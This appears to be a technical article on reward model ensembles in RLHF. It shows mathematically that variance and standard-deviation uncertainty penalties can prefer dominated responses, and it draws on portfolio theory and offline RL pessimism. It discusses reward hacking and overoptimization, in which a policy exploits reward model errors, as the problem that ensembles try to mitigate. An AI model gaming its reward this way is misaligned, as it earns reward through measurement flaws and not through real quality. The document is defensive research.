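# When uncertainty penalties on reward model ensembles prefer dominated responses

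## Reward models, ensembles and what it means for one response to dominate another

Developers often adapt a language model to human preferences in two steps. They first use human or AI preferences to train a reward model, which gives a numerical score to a prompt and response, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Reward models make mistakes, and with enough training the language model will learn to exploit them. A common defence is to train several reward models for the same task, called an ensemble, and to lower a response's score when the models' scores for it differ. Some versions of this penalty can rank one response below another even though every reward model in the ensemble scores the first one higher.

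Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt. Four models give response A a score of 0 and the fifth gives it 4. All five give response B a score of −0.3, so every model scores A higher. Now suppose we rank the responses by their mean score minus 0.5 times the variance across the models. Response A has mean 0.8 and variance 2.56, so its penalized score is 0.8 − 1.28 = −0.48. Response B has no variance and stays at −0.3. B ranks higher because the penalty grows with the square of the fifth model's score for A, while the mean grows only in proportion to it.

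The setting is ordinary. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used this penalty with five-member ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, and a strength of 0.5 worked best for one of their two optimization methods.

### From preferences to scores

Reward models learn from comparisons, largely because people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. An annotator sees a prompt x with two responses, y and y′, and marks the better one. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring y depends only on the difference between the two scores:

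P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))))

Training adjusts the scoring function R to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, developers start with a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with one that returns a single number.

Under the formula, the example's score gap of 0.3 corresponds to a 57 percent chance that an annotator prefers A to B, and the gap of 4.3 to a 99 percent chance. All five members therefore predict that most annotators would choose A, four by a narrow majority and the fifth almost unanimously.

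The formula uses only differences between scores, so the comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt leaves its fit to the data unchanged. This is harmless with one reward model but matters with an ensemble, because a variance or a minimum compares scores across members. In the example, subtracting 4 from both of the fifth member's scores leaves A ahead of B by the same margin for that member. But A now has five scores of 0, while B has four of −0.3 and one of −4.3, so the same penalty puts A far ahead, at 0 against −2.38. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term during training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, instead shift and rescale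 each member's scores using separate calibration data. Rules for combining scores assume that some step like this has been taken.

### Why optimization goes wrong

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n: sample n responses to a prompt and return the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for a high score and moves the output further from what the language model would normally write. Researchers measure that distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of best-of-n responses and the language model's own distribution. They use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 at n = 16 and 8.4 at n = 12,500, the largest value that Coste and colleagues tried.

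Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which is called the policy in this setting. Developers usually add a KL penalty to discourage the trained policy π from moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model before this stage of training. They subtract β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) from each response's score. The optimal policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β), so small gaps in the score have large effects when β is small. At β = 0.1, the gap of 0.18 between the penalized scores of B and A would make the ratio of B's probability to A's about six times what it was under the reference policy.

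A high score can come from real quality or from an error in the reward model, and both methods favor high scores from either source. Overoptimization occurs when further optimization raises the learned reward while true quality falls. It is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is measured. To study overoptimization inexpensively, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality, now commonly called a "gold reward model". They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimized against these smaller models. The gold score rose and later fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants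 fitted to each reward model, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b).

Independent noise would not cause that decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the learned score were true quality plus independent error, both normally distributed, true quality would keep rising under selection, although some of the selection would be wasted on noise. An error that is the same for every response does no harm, because it doesn't change which response is chosen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to argue that an imperfect reward model need not make true quality rise and then fall. The harmful errors are those that correlate with the kinds of response the search favours.

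More preference data improves true quality, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment, with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and learned ones of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their theory puts the attainable gain in true quality at roughly the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Their best-of-n results closely fit the predicted dependence on M. Across the range they tested, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the predicted limit set by M rises by only about 40 percent.

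Researchers train several reward models to try to find where the errors are. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 for each task and model size, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The models had similar accuracy on held-out data that resembled their training data. On a summarization task, those with 3 billion parameters averaged 71.4 percent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed more on responses produced by optimization. When two reward models from different pretraining runs were each used to pick the best of 16 responses, their top choices differed more than half the time. When members of an ensemble disagree about a response's score, the preference data probably did not determine that score, and at least one member is wrong.

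Agreement among members is much weaker evidence, because members that share an error will agree on it. Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the members' scores without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

### Four rules for combining scores

The k ensemble members give a response the scores R_1, …, R_k. These scores have mean m = (R_1 + … + R_k)/k and standard deviation s, where the variance s² is the average of (R_i − m)². The strength of the penalty is λ, here 0.5.

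| Rule | Formula | A: (0, 0, 0, 0, 4) | B: five scores of −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | m | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Minimum | lowest R_i | 0 | −0.3 |
| Variance penalty | m − λs² | −0.48 | −0.3 |
| Standard-deviation penalty | m − λs | 0 | −0.3 |

Coste and colleagues call the minimum rule worst-case optimization (WCO) and the variance penalty uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO), and later papers have kept these names. The mean offers little protection when one member scores a response far too high, since in an ensemble of five, a fifth of that error remains in the average. The minimum protects against this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, but it ignores all the other members' scores.

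Eisenstein and colleagues used the standard-deviation penalty with λ fixed at 1. This gives A a score of 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8, so this rule also ranks A below B.

The value of λ does not carry over from one penalty to the other. The standard deviation is in the same units as the scores and the variance is in squared units, so doubling every score doubles the standard-deviation penalty and quadruples the variance penalty. When computing the variance, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) divide by k − 1 in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, whereas Coste and colleagues divide by k. With five members, dividing by k − 1 makes the variance a quarter larger, and the variance penalty at λ = 0.5 would then leave A at −0.8 too.

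A value of −0.48 is strange even without the comparison with B, because it is lower than every member's score. Hahami and colleagues observe that the variance penalty can push a value below the lowest member's score, and that no probability distribution over the members' scores could justify such a value.

### Uncertainty about the reward and randomness in outcomes

The ensemble members' scores for a response are competing estimates of its quality, which is usually assumed to be a single fixed but unknown number. Uncertainty penalties are therefore only loosely analogous to investors accepting a lower average return in exchange for less variance, because an investment's return depends on events that have not happened yet.

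Hahami and colleagues treat the reward as a random variable in this sense. They note that nothing else in the problem is random in the way a robot's next state might be, because a language model's choice of next word determines the resulting text. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) study rewards that vary from one occasion to the next, as when a robot handles a fragile object and the contact differs slightly each time. They contrast this with methods that express uncertainty about a fixed reward function, which is what the ensembles of Coste and colleagues do. The members of those ensembles were trained on identical data and differed only in random seed, so the spread between them doesn't measure variation in outcomes or in annotators' tastes.

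If the fifth member's scores for both responses are right, A is better by 4.3, and if any other member's are right, A is better by 0.3. Doubt about which member to believe is therefore no reason to choose B. This argument assumes that one of the members is right. Someone could reject it by taking the lone 4 as a sign that A is exploiting the fifth member and that A's true quality is below all five scores.

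### Two kinds of dominance

Response A memberwise dominates response B when every member scores A at least as high as B and at least one member scores it higher. Decision theorists call the same relation statewise dominance, with states of the world in place of members. The members don't need a common scale, because dominance compares each member's scores only with each other. Subtracting 4 from the fifth member's scores reversed how the variance penalty ranked the two responses, but A dominated B before and after.

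First-order stochastic dominance does not depend on which ensemble member gave which score. *Loss Aversion and State-Dependent Linear Utility Functions for Monetary Returns* (2024) defines A as dominating B if, for every threshold, A is at least as likely as B to score above it, and for some threshold, A is more likely to. When ensemble members carry equal weight, this likelihood is the share of members that score the response above the threshold. Dominance can then be checked by sorting each response's scores from lowest to highest and comparing the two lists position by position. A dominates B if its score is lower at no position and higher at one or more.

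Memberwise dominance implies stochastic dominance. If A dominates B memberwise, then for any threshold, every member that scores B above it also scores A above it, so A has at least as many scores above the threshold as B. The dominance is strict because at least one member scores A higher than B. When the threshold equals that member's score for B, its score for A is above the threshold and its score for B is not, so A has at least one more score above it than B.

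Stochastic dominance does not imply memberwise dominance. Suppose two members score response C at (0, 2) and response D at (1, 0). Sorted, the lists are (0, 2) and (0, 1), so C stochastically dominates D. Yet the first member scores D higher, and if that member is right, D is the better response. This result also depends on the members sharing a common scale. Subtracting 2 from both of the second member's scores changes the lists to (0, 0) and (1, −2), and then neither response stochastically dominates the other. Stochastic dominance settles more comparisons than memberwise dominance does, but it requires treating the members as equally credible and their scores as interchangeable.

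If that is granted, it is hard to reject the principle that one should not prefer a stochastically dominated response. Wu and colleagues restate a 1969 result of Hadar and Russell that if A stochastically dominates B, then A has at least as high an expected utility as B under every utility function that never decreases. Even extreme caution therefore cannot by itself justify preferring B. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, discusses choice under uncertainty in general and describes the principle as very modest. It amounts to preferring a given chance of a better payoff to the same chance of a worse one, and Tarsney considers it better grounded than the rule of maximizing expected value.

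### Monotone rules

A rule for combining scores is monotone if raising one member's score, with the others held fixed, never lowers the result. A monotone rule never ranks a memberwise dominated response above the one that dominates it, because raising the dominated response's scores to those of the other response, one member at a time, never lowers the result.

To respect stochastic dominance, a rule must be monotone and must also treat members alike, so that swapping two members' scores doesn't change the result. A rule that reports only the first member's score is monotone, but it gives C a 0 and D a 1. All four rules in the table treat members alike.

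A rule that treats members alike respects stochastic dominance exactly when it is monotone. Suppose the rule is monotone and A stochastically dominates B. Sorting each response's scores doesn't change its result, because the rule treats members alike. A's sorted scores are at least as high as B's in every position, so by monotonicity A's result is at least as high. Conversely, suppose the rule respects stochastic dominance and one member's score rises. The new list memberwise dominates the old one, so it also stochastically dominates it, and the result cannot fall. *Cost-efficiency in Incomplete Markets* (2022) gives a general form of this equivalence for financial payoffs, where treating members alike becomes "law-invariance", meaning that payoffs with the same distribution receive the same value.

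Here, a rule respects dominance if it never scores a response below one it dominates, so ties are allowed. For example, the minimum rule gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 4) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) the same score, while the mean scores the first higher.

Of these four rules, the same ones pass under either notion of dominance. The mean and the minimum are monotone and respect both notions. A rule that penalizes disagreement passes or fails depending on whether raising a single member's score can lower the result.

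## When subtracting disagreement punishes a higher score

Raising one member's score for a response raises the mean and changes the spread of the scores. If that score was the lowest, a small rise brings the scores closer together and shrinks the penalty, so the penalized score rises by more than the mean. If it was already the highest, the scores move further apart and the penalty grows. The penalized score falls if the penalty grows by more than the mean. How easily this happens depends on how the penalty measures spread.

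### The variance penalty

Suppose member i's score R_i rises by a very small amount. The mean m rises by 1/k of that amount, and the variance s² changes at a rate of (2/k)(R_i − m). The shift in the mean drops out of the second rate because the gaps between the scores and their mean always add up to zero. The penalized score m − λs² therefore changes at the rate

(1/k)(1 − 2λ(R_i − m))

Raising R_i lowers the penalized score when R_i exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ). Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for best-of-n, which puts the threshold at 1 unit, and λ = 0.1 for reinforcement learning, which puts it at 5. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scoring of two responses 73 percent of the time if the scores differ by 1, and more than 99 percent of the time if they differ by 5.

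A smaller λ raises the threshold, but no positive λ makes the variance penalty monotone for every possible list of scores. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of members, k, if the variance is computed by dividing by k. Dividing by k − 1 instead multiplies the threshold by (k − 1)/k, so with five members, thresholds of 1 and 5 become 0.8 and 4.

In the opening example, response A had the scores (0, 0, 0, 0, 4). Let the fifth score be x instead of 4. The mean is then 0.2x and the variance is 0.16x², so at λ = 0.5 the penalized score is 0.2x − 0.08x². The penalized score peaks at x = 1.25, where the fifth score is 1 unit above the mean of 0.25, and is negative when x is above 2.5.

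| Fifth score x | Mean | Variance | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | Standard-deviation penalty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.225 | −0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.56 | −0.48 | 0.544 | −0.8 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 | 6.25 | −1.875 | 0.625 | −1.25 |
| 12.5 | 2.5 | 25 | −10 | 0 | −2.5 |

At λ = 0.1 the same rise and fall takes place over a range five times as wide.

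The rates of change for the k members add up to 1, so they work like the weights in a weighted average, except that some can be negative. For response A at λ = 0.5, the first four members have a weight of 0.36 each and the fifth has a weight of −0.44. If a small edit to A raises all five members' scores equally, the penalized score rises by the same amount. If the edit raises only the fifth member's score, the penalized score falls.

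For a larger increase in one member's score, the penalized score falls if the average of that member's gaps above the mean before and after the change exceeds 1/(2λ). When the fifth score rises from 0 to 4, its gap rises from 0 to 3.2, so the average is 1.6, above the threshold of 1.

### Totals below every member's score

Response A's penalized score is −0.48, although its lowest member score is 0. All five members score Response B at −0.3, so it incurs no penalty and ranks above A, even though every member scores it lower than A. The same is true of any response that all five members score at the same value between −0.48 and 0.

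The penalized score falls below the lowest member's score only when some member is more than 1/λ above the mean m. This is twice the distance beyond which a small increase in a member's score lowers the penalized score. Every score R_i lies between the lowest and the highest, so (max − R_i)(R_i − min) is never negative. Averaging this product over the members gives s² ≤ (max − m)(m − min), where s² is the variance. If max − m is at most 1/λ, then λs² is at most m − min, so the penalized score m − λs² is at least min. At λ = 0.5, falling below the minimum requires a member more than 2 units above the mean, and the fifth member passes that distance at x = 2.5.

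The ranking can go wrong well before that point. A fifth score of 2 gives a penalized score of 0.08, which is still above zero. But a fifth score of 1.25 gives 0.125, so the response with the lower fifth score wins.

Coste and colleagues justify the penalty as a way to stop the policy from exploiting one faulty member, and it does act most strongly on a lone high score. The lists (0, 0, 0, 0, x) and (x, x, x, x, 0) have the same variance. In the first, the high score is 0.8x above the mean and reaches the threshold of 1 at x = 1.25. In the second, each high score is only 0.2x above the mean and reaches the threshold at x = 5.

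That purpose doesn't require lowering the total when a member's score rises, though. The minimum rule gives (0, 0, 0, 0, x) a total of 0 for every positive x, so the policy gains nothing by exploiting the fifth member. Under the variance penalty, once x passes 2.5, the response's total is lower than it would have been if the fifth member had also given it a 0.

Hahami and colleagues recommend setting λ to 1/(2β), where β is the KL coefficient, on the assumption that uncertainty about the reward follows a normal distribution. The threshold 1/(2λ) then equals β, which can be very small. In Coste and colleagues' main reinforcement learning comparison, the variance penalty performed best with a KL coefficient of 0.01. The recommended λ would then be 50, which is 500 times the value used in that comparison, and any further rise in a score already 0.01 above the mean would count against the response.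 Hahami and colleagues say that the two coefficients have different roles and need not be equal, and they allow for replacing β with a multiple cβ, which would raise the threshold to cβ.

They illustrate the drop below the minimum with ten members. Eight give a suspect response a high score, and two flag it with a low score. With λ = 1/(2β) and their variance computed by dividing by k − 1, the penalized score falls below the two low scores once the gap between the high and low scores exceeds 9β. If only one of the ten had given the high score, a gap above 2β would be enough.

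### The standard-deviation penalty

For the standard-deviation penalty m − λs, the corresponding rate is

(1/k)(1 − λ(R_i − m)/s)

Raising one ensemble member's score lowers the penalized total if that score is already more than 1/λ standard deviations above the ensemble mean.

In a list of k scores, none can be more than √(k − 1) standard deviations above the mean. If one score is g above the mean, the other scores' gaps from the mean must add up to −g, and the sum of their squares is smallest, at g²/(k − 1), when the gaps are all equal. The sum of all k squared gaps is ks², where s is the standard deviation, so ks² is at least g² + g²/(k − 1) = g²k/(k − 1), and g is at most s√(k − 1). The standard-deviation penalty is therefore monotone for every list of k scores if and only if λ is at most 1/√(k − 1). If the standard deviation comes from the sample formula, which divides by k − 1, the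 limit is 1/√k.

| Members | Largest safe λ, dividing by k | Largest safe λ, dividing by k − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Eisenstein and colleagues used five members and λ = 1, which is about twice the limit under either formula. The list (0, 0, 0, 0, x) has a mean of 0.2x and a standard deviation of 0.4x, so at λ = 1 the total is −0.2x for every positive x, and any increase in x lowers it. At λ = 0.5 the two terms cancel, so the total stays at 0, which is why this penalty tied A with the minimum rule in the earlier comparison.

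The failure at λ = 1 can occur without an outlier. The evenly spaced scores (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the penalized score is 3 − 1.41 = 1.59. The top score is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean. Raising it to 6 increases the mean to 3.2 and the standard deviation to 1.72, which lowers the penalized score to 1.48.

Halving every score changes no ranking under the standard-deviation penalty, so rescaling doesn't affect whether that penalty is safe. Under the variance penalty, halving every score doubles the threshold in the original units. A developer could therefore make the variance penalty safe for any bounded set of scores by shrinking them enough, but this would also weaken the penalty.

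*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, computes lower bounds for ensembles as the mean score minus a multiple of the sample standard deviation. The limit of 1/√k applies to that multiple, so a multiple of 1 or more exceeds it for any ensemble with at least two members.

### The same flaw in portfolio theory

Economists met this problem decades earlier. In the 1950s Harry Markowitz proposed choosing between investments by weighing their mean return against its variance. In 1969 the Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch argued that this approach is logically absurd. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, illustrate Borch's argument with two lottery tickets that each have an even chance of winning. The first pays 25 or loses 5, and the second pays 45 or loses 5. Their means are 10 and 20, and their variances are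 225 and 625. Someone who judges only by mean and variance, and who is indifferent between those two pairs of figures, has to be indifferent between the tickets, even though the second is obviously better because it pays more for a win and loses no more otherwise.

The variance penalty gives the two tickets equal scores at λ = 0.025 and ranks the worse one first at any higher λ. With the standard-deviation penalty, the tie occurs at λ = 1, which is also the limit for a two-member ensemble in the table above.

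Borch's construction explains this match. It starts from any two combinations of mean and standard deviation, one of them higher in both, and produces a gamble for each. The two gambles have the same probabilities and share one outcome, but the other outcome is higher in one gamble. If the standard-deviation penalty rates the two combinations equally, the outcome that differs has probability λ²/(1 + λ²), which is one half at λ = 1 and one fifth at λ = 0.5. In an ensemble of k equally weighted members, the smallest probability available is 1/k, when only one member gives that outcome. Setting λ²/(1 + λ²) equal to 1/k gives λ = 1/√(k − 1), the same limit as before.

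Borch kept teaching mean-variance analysis but warned students that it "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice", a warning investors ignored. Johnstone and Lindley think Borch went too far in claiming that nobody could coherently trade mean against variance. They take the tickets to show only that nobody can reasonably be indifferent between *every* pair of gambles with the given figures.

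In a 1977 reply, the economist Baron tied mean-variance rankings to expected utility with a quadratic utility function, u(x) = 2ax − x². This is a weak defence for reward model ensembles, because quadratic utility rises only until x = a and then falls, so it also treats a large enough reward as worse than a smaller one. It also doesn't justify the variance penalty's formula, because expected quadratic utility includes the square of the mean and the penalty does not.

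A later example, in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2004), compares two investments across four equally likely states of the world. One pays (1, 2, 3, 4) and the other pays (1, 2, 3, 5). With a variance penalty equivalent to λ = 1, the first scores 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25 and the second scores 2.75 − 2.1875 = 0.5625. The second scores lower even though it pays at least as much in every state and more in one. If ensemble members replace the states, the same penalty violates memberwise dominance.

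Maccheroni and colleagues also identify exactly where mean-variance preferences are monotone. They write the penalty as θ/2 times the variance, so θ is 2λ. Their "domain of monotonicity" contains the prospects whose payoff never exceeds the mean by more than 1/θ, which is the threshold 1/(2λ) derived above. They regard mean-variance preferences as economically meaningful only inside this set, and they propose a monotone replacement for use outside it. At λ = 1, both investments in the example are outside the set. It allows payoffs up to 0.5 above the mean, while the 4 in (1, 2, 3, 4) is 1.5 above its mean and the 5 in (1, 2, 3, 5) is 2.25 above.

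Wang and Chen (2024), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, use a coin toss to show what happens at the edge of the set. At λ = 0.5, a bet that pays 1 on heads and −1 on tails scores −0.5, and its higher payoff is exactly 1 unit above the mean. Raising the payoff on heads to 2 lowers the score to −0.625. They contrast investing, where an upward deviation can be an opportunity, with automatic control, where a deviation in either direction is an error and minimizing variance is natural.

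Checking the dominating response, A, is enough to rule out a violation. The variance-penalized score is a concave function of the ensemble's scores, so its value at a dominated response B is never higher than a straight-line projection from A using the rates of change at A. If A's highest score is within 1/(2λ) of its mean, A is inside the domain of monotonicity and none of those rates is negative. Moving down from A to B therefore cannot raise the penalized score, so no response that A dominates can outrank it. If A's highest score is further from the mean, lowering that score slightly gives a dominated list of scores that would outrank A, though the language model may never produce a response with those scores.

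The flaw also affects optimization, where the options vary continuously. Maccheroni and colleagues describe an investor who divides money between a safe asset and a risky one, with λ = 5. The risky asset has five possible returns, and the best, 1.05, has a 10 percent chance. The investor's optimal holding of the risky asset is 2.08 times their wealth, financed partly by borrowing. If the best return rises to 1.10 and nothing else changes, the optimal holding drops to 1.36 times their wealth. If it rises to 3, the holding drops to 0.06. Some reduction is defensible, because a smaller holding now earns the same in the good state and loses less in the bad ones. But the holding keeps falling towards zero as the best return grows without limit.

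### Comparing two particular responses

Two responses sampled from a language model will usually differ in every member's score. Suppose A dominates B, and write A's scores as B's scores plus a list of improvements d, none of them negative. The variance of A's scores is the variance of B's, plus the variance of d, plus twice the covariance between B and d. Under the variance penalty, B therefore ranks above A when

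λ(Var d + 2 Cov(B, d)) > mean of d

In the opening example, d is (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 4.3), with a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 2.56. The covariance is zero because B's scores are all the same. The left side is 1.28, and B wins by 0.18.

An improvement can increase disagreement in two ways. Its size may vary across members, which makes Var d large. It may also be largest for the members that scored B highest, which makes the covariance positive. When the improvement comes mainly from members that scored B low, the covariance is negative, which lowers the penalty on A. When every member scores A higher than B by the same amount, both terms are zero and A always wins.

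A response outside the domain of monotonicity still beats most of the responses it dominates. If all five members had scored B at −1, A's mean would have been 1.8 higher than B's, and A would have won by −0.48 to −1. The penalty is most likely to favor the dominated response when most members score it only slightly lower. Best-of-n with a large n makes such close competitors more likely, but how often members' scores spread far enough apart is an empirical question.

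For the standard-deviation penalty, B wins when λ times the increase in the standard deviation exceeds the mean of d. That increase cannot exceed the standard deviation of d, so a violation requires the standard deviation of the improvements to be more than 1/λ times their mean. At λ = 1, the standard deviation must exceed the mean, as it does in the opening example (1.6 against 1.1). This condition doesn't involve B's scores, which matters when those scores contain arbitrary constants.

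### Arbitrary constants in the scores

Preference training leaves an arbitrary constant in each ensemble member's scores for a prompt, and these constants can cause a dominance violation under the variance penalty.

Suppose an ensemble has two members and λ = 0.5. Both members give response B a score of 0. The first also gives response A a 0, and the second gives it a 1, so d is (0, 1). A's scores have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalized score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. B's is 0, so A, the better response, still ranks above B.

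Subtracting 2 from all the first member's scores for this prompt and adding 2 to all the second's doesn't affect how well either member fits the preference data. B's scores become (−2, 2), with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, so its penalized score is −2. A's scores become (−2, 3), with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 6.25, so its penalized score is −2.625. B, the worse response, now has the higher penalized score, although each member makes the same predictions as before about which response annotators would prefer.

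In general, adding a list of constants c to the members' scores changes A's lead over B by −2λ Cov(c, d). In this example the change is −1, which turns a lead of 0.375 into a deficit of 0.625. With the constants the other way round, A's lead would have grown to 1.375. The variance of the constants doesn't affect the ranking because it lowers both responses' totals equally.

With scores of (−2, 2), the weights from earlier are 1.5 for the first member and −0.5 for the second. Because an accident of training has made the second member's weight negative, a small improvement that raises only that member's score will lower the total for any response to this prompt with scores near these values.

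The standard-deviation penalty is less vulnerable to constants. They cancel out of d, so they cannot create a violation when the improvements are even enough to pass the test above, or when λ is within the limit for the ensemble's size. They can still change the ranking of two responses when neither dominates the other.

One remedy is the term that Eisenstein and colleagues add to the training loss to pull the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. With a small coefficient η, the term is

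η(R(x, y) + R(x, y′))²

If both members centre A and B perfectly in the two-member example, the first gives both responses 0, and the second gives A 0.5 and B −0.5. The variances are equal, so the penalties cancel and A leads by 0.5. The penalties also cancel for any other pair that every member centres perfectly, because each member's score for B is then the negative of its score for A, which makes the variances equal.

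This protection doesn't extend to responses from different training pairs. Suppose the preference data paired the original A, at (0, 0, 0, 0, 4), with a response at (0, 0, 0, 0, −4), and paired B with a response that all five members scored at 0.3. Each member's scores sum to zero within both pairs, yet the variance penalty still ranks B above A at λ = 0.5. Centring removes a meaningless source of disagreement, but the remaining disagreement about how good a response is can be enough to cause a violation.

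*RewardUQ* applies the same centring term to its ensembles and describes it as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook, since the constants can otherwise produce large standard deviations that do not reflect real uncertainty. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, leaves the term off by default, but the *TRL documentation* offers it as an option with an example coefficient of 0.01. The documentation also mentions a common alternative, subtracting a reward model's average score. This removes the part of the constant that is the same for every prompt, but the part that varies from prompt to prompt remains and can still reverse a ranking.

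## Lower confidence bounds and the shape of the uncertainty

A score lowered for disagreement can be treated as a lower confidence bound, a value that the true reward exceeds with a stated high probability. Ranking options by such bounds is common in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of past decisions without trying new ones. Developers who optimize against reward models trained on a fixed set of comparisons face a similar problem. Offline learning theory guarantees a limit on how much reward can be lost through a dominance violation, but only if the bounds are valid.

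### Choosing the best lower bound

The simplest offline problem has several actions, each with an unknown average reward and some past results. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why choosing the action with the highest estimated reward can go wrong. Suppose every action's true average is 0 and individual results have a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for an action with 100 past results will usually be within 0.2 of zero, but with only one result it could easily be 1 or 2. The highest estimate therefore tends to belong to an action with little data, even if that action is worse than the others.

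The pessimistic remedy is to subtract an allowance for error from each estimate. Let r(a) be the true reward of action a, m(a) its estimate, and G(a) a bound on the error, so that m(a) and r(a) differ by at most G(a) for every action. Let â be the action with the highest m(a) − G(a), and let a* be the action that is truly best. Then

r(â) ≥ m(â) − G(â) ≥ m(a*) − G(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2G(a*)

The outer steps follow from the error bound, and the middle step holds because â has the highest lower bound. The chosen action therefore loses at most 2G(a*). Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for sequences of decisions, where the loss is at most twice the expected sum of the error bounds along the optimal policy's path.

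Without the subtraction, the same reasoning only bounds the loss by G(a*) + G(â), and G(â) may be huge because a poorly tested action can have the highest estimate. Jiang and Xie (2025) add in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that a* can be replaced by any other action. So if the best action has hardly any data, the chosen action still cannot do much worse than a well-tested action that is nearly as good.

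This limits how much true reward a dominance violation can lose. If a rule picks response B over a response A that dominates it, substituting A for a* shows that the loss is at most 2G(A). In the opening example, the members score A at (0, 0, 0, 0, 4) and B at −0.3 each, and the variance penalty subtracts 1.28 from A's mean of 0.8. If the penalties are valid error bounds, choosing B loses at most 2.56. If the first four members are right, the loss is 0.3. If the fifth is right, the loss is 4.3, which exceeds 2.56 because A's true reward is 3.2 above its mean and the penalty of 1.28 was not a valid error bound.

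The guarantee doesn't prevent violations. It is also loosest when A's penalty is large, which is when violations tend to occur.

### When the bounds are valid

The bounds have to hold for all candidates at once, because a search for high scores will find any candidate whose lower bound is too high. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) subtracts √(2 log(k/δ)) standard errors from each estimate, where k here is the number of actions and 1 − δ is the probability that every bound holds. For 95 percent confidence, that is 3.4 standard errors with 16 candidates and 5.0 with 12,500.

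If the spread across an ensemble were an accurate standard error, a standard-deviation penalty would need a λ of about 3.4 to give the same assurance in best-of-16. Eisenstein and colleagues used a λ of 1. With five members, any λ above 0.5 can rank a dominated response above the one that dominates it, so raising λ to make the bounds valid also makes the penalized score less monotone.

The spread also doesn't reflect errors that the members share. If the error in the members' mean can exceed G by up to e, the limit on the loss becomes 2G(a*) + 2e. Afrin and Shihab's result implies that nobody can determine e from the scores alone.

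In the bandit setting, lower confidence bounds do not have the monotonicity problem. The penalty in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) shrinks as the number of past results for an action grows, and doesn't depend on how high those results were. Raising an action's estimate therefore raises its lower bound by the same amount. An ensemble's spread, by contrast, depends on the scores themselves.

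In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply a penalty of the safer kind to best-of-n. They train a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error, which is larger for unusual responses, from the reward score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, selecting responses by the reward model alone reached 79.3 percent accuracy but fell to 71.5 percent at n = 512. With the penalty, accuracy at n = 512 was 81.1 percent.

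Their results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, suggest that the penalty's benefit didn't come from an accurate bound on the reward. At n = 512, selecting by the reward model alone gave 1.7 percent accuracy, and selecting by the penalized score gave 11.0 percent. Selecting only by lowest prediction error, without the reward model, gave 22.1 percent. The reward model made selection worse on these tasks, and avoiding unusual responses was enough to do better.

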